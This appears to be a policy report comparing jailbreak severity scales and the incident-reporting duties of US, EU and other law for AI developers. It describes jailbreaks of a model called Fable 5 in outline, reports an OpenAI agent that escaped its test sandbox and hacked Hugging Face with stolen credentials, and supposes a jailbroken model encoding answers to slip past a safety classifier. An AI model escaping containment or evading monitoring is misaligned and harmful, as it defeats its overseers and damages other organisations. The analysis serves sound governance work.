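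Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories. But a jailbreak that gets the model to write prohibited malware scores 0 on capability gain if the attacker could get equally good malware from existing tools.

### How the CNAS axes differ

CNAS published its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. They form part of a proposal for a government process to assess jailbreaks:

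- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts in one domain, or for many across several domains.
- Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or in long tasks that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is mild or already available to capabilities that could cause severe harm and are otherwise out of reach.
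- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. At the low end only one sophisticated team can, and at the high end someone has published the prompt.

CNAS does not assign numbers to these axes or give a formula for combining them. This leaves more to the assessor's judgement than CJS does, and two assessors who agree on every axis could still disagree about overall severity.

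The two scales would treat some jailbreaks differently. A single prompt that makes a model answer questions about hacking, nerve agents and pathogens would reach the top of the CNAS universality axis, but an assessor using CJS would count only the hacking. The scales also differ on long tasks. UK AISI's attack on Fable 5 first worked in single exchanges, and within days the institute had extended it to longer agentic work. An assessor using the CNAS scale could record that change directly on the depth axis, while one using CJS would have to reflect it in the score for breadth or ease of weaponization.

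CJS and the CNAS axes would disagree most about a universal jailbreak of a weak model. If someone posts a prompt that defeats all the safeguards of a model no more capable than its free competitors, CJS rates it 0. On the CNAS axes, the same prompt scores at or near the top for universality and diffusion and at the bottom for unlocks, and CNAS has no rule that the low score outweighs the others. CJS is the better guide to whether the prompt is an emergency, but only the CNAS scores show that the developer's safeguards have failed completely, and they may fail again on its next, stronger model.

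### The Amazon finding on both scales

Anthropic classes the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak because it reached only the classifiers' safety margin. The table scores the finding on both scales. The scores are the author's own, based on public descriptions of Amazon's experiment and on Anthropic's later tests. CNAS does not use numbers, so the table numbers the three steps CNAS lists for universality and for depth.

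| Scale and axis | Author's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | 0 | Other models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration |
| CJS: other three axes | Not scored | Zero capability gain ends the scoring |
| CJS: level | CJS-0 | |
| CNAS: universality | 2 of 3 | It worked for several requests in one domain |
| CNAS: depth | 1 or 2 of 3 | No public account describes a long task that the model carried out by itself |
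| CNAS: unlocks | Lowest | The capabilities shown were already available |
| CNAS: diffusion | Low at first | A skilled team found it and reported it privately |

The CJS result depends entirely on the first row, and Anthropic's comparison covered only the known and planted flaws in Amazon's report. If the jailbreak also worked for harder flaws that other models miss, its capability gain could be as high as 4, and the other axes would count.

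Breadth would be above 0 because the technique exposed more than one vulnerability. Ease of weaponization would be harder to score because rewording the request took little skill, but the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into working scripts. Discoverability would have been 0 while Amazon kept the technique confidential, then risen within days when Anthropic partly described it. Anthropic's public statement of June 12 said the method involved asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, which gives an attacker a starting point even without the full prompt.

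By June 12, nobody had published the comparison with other models, so officials could not have known whether the capability gain was 0 or 4. CJS has no level for a finding whose severity is still unknown. An honest early report would give a range, explain what is missing and name the test that would narrow the range. For the Amazon finding, that test was running Fable 5 and other models on harder code.

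### The moving baseline

Anthropic argues that the severity of the same output can change over time. Its example is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, so capability gain is above 0 and the assessor continues to the other axes. The author would score capability gain at 4, because an unknown flaw in software used across the internet fits Anthropic's description of the maximum. If the technique found only Log4Shell, breadth would be 0, which would limit the total. But Anthropic's first reason for raising a level, a new critical flaw in widely used software, would clearly apply.

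Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVSS base score is 10, the maximum, at both dates, because that score describes the flaw itself, regardless of who already knows about it.

The main weakness of a relative baseline is that scores can fall while the total risk grows. Suppose a jailbreak lets one model write exploits that no other model can write, and it scores 4 for capability gain. A year later, several public models can write the same exploits, so an identical jailbreak scores 0, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous. Every developer could then truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing.

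Weak safeguards at one company could also lower the severity scores of jailbreaks of another company's models. If "widely available" includes what an attacker can get from a model as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5, the least protected capable model sets the baseline for the whole industry. Anthropic's draft does not specify whether assessors should count such models.

David Sacks took the opposite approach in June, arguing that any jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. A fixed standard like that does not weaken as models improve. The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) from 0DIN, an AI bug bounty programme that Mozilla started, is closer to this approach. Each of its modules gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model produces, and these scores feed into an overall score from 0 to 10 (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). A rival's new release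 does not change the result. But a fixed standard can give a high score to information that any attacker could easily find elsewhere.

The best defence of CJS is that a report should measure added risk, because fixing the jailbreak can remove only that risk. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that free models can find would barely slow an attacker and would deprive defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic makes this argument about vulnerability finding in general, and cites the US government's position that responsibly disclosing new vulnerabilities is nearly always in the national interest.

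That reply is convincing when the question is how urgently to fix one jailbreak. It does not help a government that wants to know how dangerous AI models have become overall, which requires testing the models' capabilities against a fixed standard. A single report can serve both purposes if it describes what the model produced and gives the date of the comparison. It should also list the tools and models in the baseline and state whether anyone had to jailbreak those models first. A reader could then rescore the finding a year later.

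### What a score leaves out

Software security shows the risk of relying on a severity score alone. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Security specialists responded by building other tools, including the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair mandates for US federal agencies with a decision framework that includes more context.

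CJS has a similar gap, since none of its four axes covers what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbroken customer service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. The technique may be identical, but the second case is far more dangerous.

The axes also don't measure whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. This omission is surprising because Anthropic's own example of the most severe class is a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks. An assessor could still raise the level because of active use, since Anthropic does not present its list of reasons for doing so as complete. Making active use a standard question would be safer, because an assessor in a hurry may overlook an optional one.

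### Who does the grading

Developers usually grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often against criteria they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this makes grades inconsistent, so a finding that one developer rates most serious may hardly matter to another. They also argue that developers have an incentive to give low grades, because a successful universal jailbreak damages their reputation. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to reports but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are, set their own timetables for a fix and do not guarantee that they will act.

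This is first-hand evidence from people who work with several developers, but it gives only the testers' side. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not compare developers' grades with independent grades of the same jailbreaks, so the size of any bias is unknown. Finders can also be biased, because a researcher may want a larger bounty or more attention, and a competitor may gain from making a rival's model look unsafe.

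Even one company can define a universal jailbreak in different ways. Anthropic's bounty programme defines it as one that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the prompt. In the company's system card for Fable 5, the test is whether the technique unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. A jailbreak that works on nearly every hacking request and on nothing else would meet the system card's definition but arguably not the bounty programme's.

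Anthropic answered part of the criticism by publishing CJS, since outsiders can now check a grade against stated criteria. The rule against lowering a level also prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away. But the developer can still choose low scores for the individual axes. Capability gain leaves the most room for bias, because a score of 0 ends the process and the score depends on which models the developer compares and which tasks it gives them. An outside body that repeats only one part of a developer's assessment should repeat this comparison.

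Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish grading criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. This would make a pattern of low grading visible without disclosing the jailbreaks. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading.

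The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale maintained by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and suggests moving the work to an established security organisation such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software risks. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which also covers problems such as data poisoning. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Other founding members come from NIST and the NSA, but also from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so developers would still have some influence over the scale, though less than they have now.

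Some published measures test whole models, which avoids the question of who grades a single finding. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, calculates a "resilience gap", which is the share of safe responses in normal use minus the share under known jailbreak attacks. A model that responds safely 95% of the time in normal use and 75% under attack would have a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap measures how well a model's safeguards resist known attacks, but not how much harm a newly reported jailbreak could do.

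### Biological and chemical weapons

CJS covers only cyberattacks, and developers have no agreed scale for jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call on developers to create shared grading for other catastrophic risks, and name BioTIER as an existing standard they could draw on for the criteria. JEF includes chemical and biological modules, but these measure how much prohibited content a model produces, and a long answer would not necessarily help someone build a weapon.

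Developers could not apply the CJS axes to biology without changing them. Under capability gain, Anthropic gives more weight to output that speeds up experts than to output that helps only novices. For biological weapons, help to novices may be the greater concern, because a lack of expertise is part of what stops most people from making them.

Checking the output is also harder. A tester can try an exploit on an isolated computer, but nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen or nerve agent by following them, so specialists have to judge the text, and they may disagree. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would bring in outside specialists to validate such material.

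FAR.AI's leaderboard offers one measure that works across all three domains, which is how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. But cost cannot stand in for severity, because an expensive jailbreak can produce more dangerous answers than a cheap one. For now, someone who finds a biological or chemical jailbreak has to explain in words whom it would help and what it would let them do that they could not do before.

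### Progress towards a shared scale

Anthropic called CJS an early draft and asked for criticism from academia, industry, civil society and government. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported the effort and urged other developers to join it.

On November 10, Ferreira reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. Its criteria of capability gain, scope and ease of deployment closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic, so its proposal could win wider support than a scale published by one developer. Resilient Cyber's objection would still apply, because the Forum represents the companies whose models it would grade.

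It is unclear whether the Forum's system will replace CJS or exist alongside it. Two similar scales could easily confuse readers if people quote a level without saying which scale it comes from. Until the industry and governments settle on one, anyone grading a jailbreak should name the scale and its version, and give the overall level along with the score and evidence for each axis.

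## When United States law requires a report

No United States law requires anyone to report a jailbreak to the government just because it received a high severity grade. California's SB 53, the main reporting law in force in early December 2026, requires a report in almost all cases only after a model has contributed to serious harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline but apparently requires reports in much the same circumstances. Federal law has no equivalent duty, although a 2023 executive order came close to creating one.

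### Who must report under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, contains the definitions that determine who must report. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

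SB 53 requires frontier developers, whatever their size, to report incidents, but only those involving their own models. Amazon therefore had no duty under the law to report what its researchers found in Fable 5, and an independent researcher would have none either. The public may report incidents to the same state office, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

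### What counts as an incident in California

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
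- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

A jailbreak works through prompts and leaves the weights alone, so the provision on weights will rarely apply. The provisions on catastrophic risk and loss of control both require actual harm.

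Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. It concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a typical jailbreak the user deceives the model. But an attacker might tell a jailbroken model to encode its answers so that a safety classifier misses them, and the model would then arguably be using a deceptive technique to defeat monitoring. If an outsider did this to get help with a nerve agent, the developer could have to report it before any attack. The exception for tests would probably apply if the developer's own testers did it. The Act does not define "deceptive techniques", so this reading is uncertain.

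The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the duty further. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
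- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

As a result, the Act treats weapons and cyber jailbreaks very differently. A jailbroken model that gives someone expert help with a pathogen fits the definition if enough people are at risk. But a criminal who gets malware from a jailbroken model and directs the attack is supervising the attack, so even a devastating one might not qualify. This is odd, because the Act's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that justify it. The Act does not specify whose oversight counts, so a prosecutor could argue that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful human oversight".

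The Act also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". The CJS baseline includes other models, so an output that another model already provides could score zero for capability gain and still count towards catastrophic risk in California.

California legislators limited some categories of incident in SB 53 to those that actually cause harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, lists this among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Another change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

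### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report includes the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A developer that learns someone is about to use a jailbreak to make a weapon has good reason to call the police, but SB 53 does not clearly require it to, because the situation may not count as a critical safety incident.

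Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot use that law to get them. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 1, 2027, the office must give the Legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary of incidents.

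A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty provision does not cover them.

### Other ways a jailbreak can come to light

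A developer that doesn't disclose an unused jailbreak still may not lie about the danger. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. If a company finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and then announces that nobody can get such help from its model, the announcement would probably be illegal. It would be allowed if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds, for example because it had tested a fix and believed it worked.

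Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A serious jailbreak could affect the conclusions of either assessment. But the Assembly committee points out that the bill sets no particular standards for the published disclosures, so a published summary might not mention the jailbreak.

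SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework. If the developer voluntarily commits in that framework to telling the government about universal jailbreaks, failing to do so violates the law.

### The Hugging Face test

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent that nobody had jailbroken escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The state said that the incident did not meet California's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That incident was a real break-in at another company, so a jailbreak that testers have only demonstrated is very unlikely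 to be reportable.

OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway and in August asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose its confidential information. This would catch some dangerous behaviour before anyone is harmed. But the proposal concerns what models do to other organisations' systems, so it would not clearly cover a jailbreak that only produces a forbidden answer.

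A developer can still be sued over an event that SB 53 does not require it to report. On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Boone reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of deception and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. A developer that knew about a dangerous jailbreak and did not fix it could face similar accusations.

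There is a good argument for a high threshold. Testers find jailbreaks so often that a duty to report each one would overwhelm a state emergency office with technical findings. The office would also accumulate working attacks that criminals would want to steal. But a report that arrives only after mass casualties comes too late to prevent them or to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. A better threshold would exclude most jailbreaks but cover any universal jailbreak, used or not, that gives substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks.

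California has not lowered its reporting threshold but may do so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that the state will need to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model. These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. He has already signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern independent assessors and auditors of AI systems.

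SB 53's built-in review may not address the problem either. The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but does not require this for "critical safety incident".

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would rewrite much of it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Until then, developers owe New York no reports under the Act.

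The rewriting of the bill probably removed a duty to report some unused jailbreaks. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required reports of a "safety incident", which could include a critical failure of technical controls or unauthorised use of a model. An event could qualify without causing harm if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could plausibly have met that test.

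Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, writes that the amendments align the Act with California's. LegiPlex (2026), a service that tracks legislation, describes the duty as covering "critical safety incidents", the term SB 53 uses. If New York defines it the same way, a jailbreak that has caused no harm will usually fall outside the duty there too. But the definitions may differ, so a developer should check the one in the final amendment, S8828, before relying on the comparison.

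New York kept a stricter deadline than California. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they know or reasonably believe that one has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts this with California's law, which allows 15 days and applies only if an incident has definitely occurred. In New York, a company could not wait for a full investigation to confirm that its model contributed to an attack. But finding a jailbreak would not be enough to require a report, because the company would still need reason to believe that a reportable incident had occurred.

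A new office in the New York Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will oversee developers' transparency and reporting. The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it could explain how developers should treat a severe jailbreak, although a rule cannot extend the duty to report beyond what the statute allows. As in California, large frontier developers have the heaviest obligations, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

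Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company operating nationally needs to check the Illinois law's definitions and start date separately.

### The federal reporting rule of 2023

For about a year, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results with the Commerce Department, along with their training plans and how they protected their models' weights. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. The order initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later adopted. It set a lower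 threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The federal duty to report depended on what testers found and applied even if no one had been harmed. The tests it covered included whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop and whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A company whose red team found a universal jailbreak in either area would probably have had to report it. The order also required companies to describe the measures they had taken in response to their tests.

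In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting procedure. Companies would have told the bureau each quarter about relevant training plans, then answered its questions, including about red-team results, within 30 days. This would have given officials regular information on how well safeguards worked but not fast warning of new jailbreaks, since one found just after a quarterly filing could have gone unreported for months.

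The department never finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending the duty to report red-team results.

### Federal duties now

No federal law or order now requires a developer to report a jailbreak just because it has found one. Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord, both from 2026, rely on voluntary cooperation. However, a developer that sells its models to the government may have agreed to additional reporting in its contract, and agencies can demand information in an investigation.

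The closest general reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which Congress passed to make operators of essential services report serious cyber incidents. If an attacker used a jailbroken model to break into a power company, the law would apply more to the power company than to the model's developer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a reportable incident still had no settled definition four years after the law passed.

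The federal government has not overridden the state laws either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes it as actively opposing state regulation of frontier AI, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The reports from AEI in October 2026 and the Carnegie Endowment in November both treat California's law as in effect.

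SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. The Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it would violate SB 53. Congress would not have to pass a law first, because guidance qualifies.

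### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals in 2026 focused more on testing models and blocking dangerous ones than on reporting jailbreaks. On September 29, one senator blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews. A review before release could reveal a jailbreak to officials if the testers examined the model's safeguards. But the law would have to impose a separate, continuing duty on developers to report jailbreaks found after release.

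Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence of a severe jailbreak could help the government win such a case, but this provision would not require a developer to hand it over. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so it is unclear whether California's duty to report incidents would survive.

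Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main frontier AI bill already before Congress. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

Any federal duty would need a clear definition of what developers must report. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a federal framework proposed in 2026 for using the terms "severe risk" and "critical safety incident" without clearly defining them. The framework would have left CAISI to develop some of the necessary tests later, together with the companies it was measuring. Without a definition that mentions safeguard failures, two companies could find the same universal jailbreak and disagree about whether to report it.

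### A worked example

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion offers a frontier model throughout the United States. On March 1, 2027, its testers find a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give expert-level help with chemical weapons. There is no sign that anyone else has found it.

The company does not have to file an incident report with California, or with New York if the two states' definitions match. It does not have to report to the federal government unless it has agreed to. It must still follow its own safety framework and avoid misleading the public about the risk. It may also have to consider the finding in its next risk assessment.

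On March 20, an attacker who has discovered the same jailbreak releases a toxic gas with the model's help, seriously injuring 60 people. At 9 a.m. on March 22, police tell the company that the suspect used its model. At 9 a.m. on March 24, the company confirms from its records that the model gave the attacker expert help that was not available from public sources. Police believe the suspect has hidden a second canister.

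The attack is now a critical safety incident under SB 53, because a catastrophic risk has materialised and harmed more than 50 people. The table is based on the assumptions that New York uses the same definition and that the police call gave the company a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

| Recipient | Reason | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another appropriate authority | California's 24-hour rule, because the second canister poses an imminent risk | 9 a.m. on March 25 |
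| New York Department of Financial Services | New York's 72-hour rule, counted from the call on March 22 | 9 a.m. on March 25 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | California's 15-day rule, counted from the confirmation on March 24 | April 8 |
| Federal agencies | No general duty to report | None |

A cautious company would count California's deadlines from the first call too, which would move them to March 23 and April 6. It should also report to the Office of Emergency Services even if it has already told the police, because SB 53 does not clearly let one report replace the other. Federal investigators would probably contact the company and could compel it to hand over records.

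If the gas had injured 12 people, the duty to report would be less certain. SB 53 can be read narrowly, so that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm exceeds the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, or more broadly, so that it materialises when the dangerous event happens and any resulting harm counts. The narrow reading fits the wording more naturally, but courts must interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. Reporting would be safer because the report would be exempt from public records requests, and wrongly failing to report could bring a penalty.

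Even if a cyberattack seriously injured 60 people, it could be unclear whether SB 53 required the developer to report it. Suppose the attacker used a jailbroken model to write malware, then personally directed an attack that shut down hospital equipment. The developer could argue that the model acted under human supervision, so there was no catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The state could reply that an attacker's supervision should not count, or that the developer had lost control of its model.

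In these versions, California's reporting deadline never runs from March 1, when the company found the jailbreak. But the company's records would show that it had known about the weakness for almost three weeks before the attack, and victims could use them to argue that it had been negligent, even though it had met every deadline for reporting the incident.

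## When European, British or Chinese law requires a report

Developers rarely have to report an unused jailbreak in the European Union or the United Kingdom, just as in the United States. The EU comes closest to requiring it, because a developer that has signed its Code of Practice must update the safety report it files with the AI Office if a finding undermines its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. China's rules may go further. Since 2021, software makers there have had to report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours, even if nobody has exploited them, but it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

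### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk", to report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025.

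The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. The duty does not cover other people who find a flaw, so it would not have required Amazon to report its jailbreak of Fable 5.

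The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

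A jailbreak that has only produced a forbidden answer in a test normally leads to none of these. One that gets a model to reveal someone's personal data could be an exception, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the disclosure itself might break the law.

The EU definition is much broader than California's when someone is hurt. It covers a single death, whether or not a human directed the attack. If a criminal used malware from a jailbroken model to shut down hospital equipment and a patient died, the developer would probably have to report it in the EU but might not in California. If nobody was hurt and the hospital soon restored its systems, the disruption might not be "irreversible".

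The Act sets no deadline in days. The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary Code of Practice that does, with the deadline depending on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
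| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the developer learns, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain which inputs led to the harmful output and how anyone got around the safeguards, so it may have to include the jailbreak itself. The Act requires the AI Office to keep this information confidential.

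The five-day deadline covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not on the Act's own list of harms. The Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a breach that causes none of the listed harms may not be reportable. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a filing that raised this kind of doubt. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not resolve it, because the guidance covers high-risk AI systems and not the duty on general-purpose models. The Commission has published a reporting template for these models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A developer in doubt has good reason to file, because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

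### When a jailbreak undermines the developer's safety report

Developers that sign the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, or shortly afterwards in some cases. In it, they explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable, describe the safeguards and their limitations, and name the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks, including jailbreaking.

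A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the report's argument. A newly found jailbreak can provide those grounds even if it has caused no harm, depending on what the report assumed.

Suppose one developer argues that its model is safe to release because experts would need several months to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. If a tester finds one in six hours, the argument fails and the developer has to update its report. A second developer might assume that experts will get past the safeguards within hours, and rely on monitoring to catch them before they can do much harm. The same discovery might not undermine that argument, unless the jailbreak also evades the monitoring. A vague or pessimistic report can therefore lead to fewer updates than a precise and optimistic one. The AI Office can limit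 this problem by challenging vague assumptions when it first receives a report.

On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 probably would not have required an update, because other models could do what it demonstrated. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of the same model is harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed that progress at launch, so it would have undermined Anthropic's argument only if the argument depended on the attack going no further.

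The Code also lists "near misses" among the possible grounds for an update, including those that involve another company's similar model. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Read broadly, the definition covers any jailbreak that unlocks a dangerous capability. Under a narrower reading, someone must have tried to cause harm, as in an attack that police stopped. The narrower reading is more plausible, because under the broader one routine safety testing would regularly produce near misses. Either way, a developer has to update its report only if the event materially weakens its argument.

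The timetable is loose because the Code gives developers a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, with no fixed deadline for approving it. Once a developer approves the update internally, it has five business days to share it with the AI Office. For example, if a company found a jailbreak on March 1, 2027, and approved a revised report on March 15, the AI Office would have to receive it by March 22. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

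An update requires the developer to repeat its full risk assessment and, if it finds the risk unacceptable, to improve the safeguards before going ahead. It may also have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. This resembles what US officials demanded of Anthropic in June, except that the developer makes the first assessment and has to explain its reasoning in writing.

This specific duty to update applies only to companies that have signed the Code, which Meta refused to do in 2025. Companies that have not signed must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under the Act, and show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. If a signatory breaks the Code, the AI Office could use that as evidence of a breach of the Act, though it is not automatically one.

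### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine the developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under the Act, the maximum fine is €15 million if that is more than 3% of turnover. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions fail.

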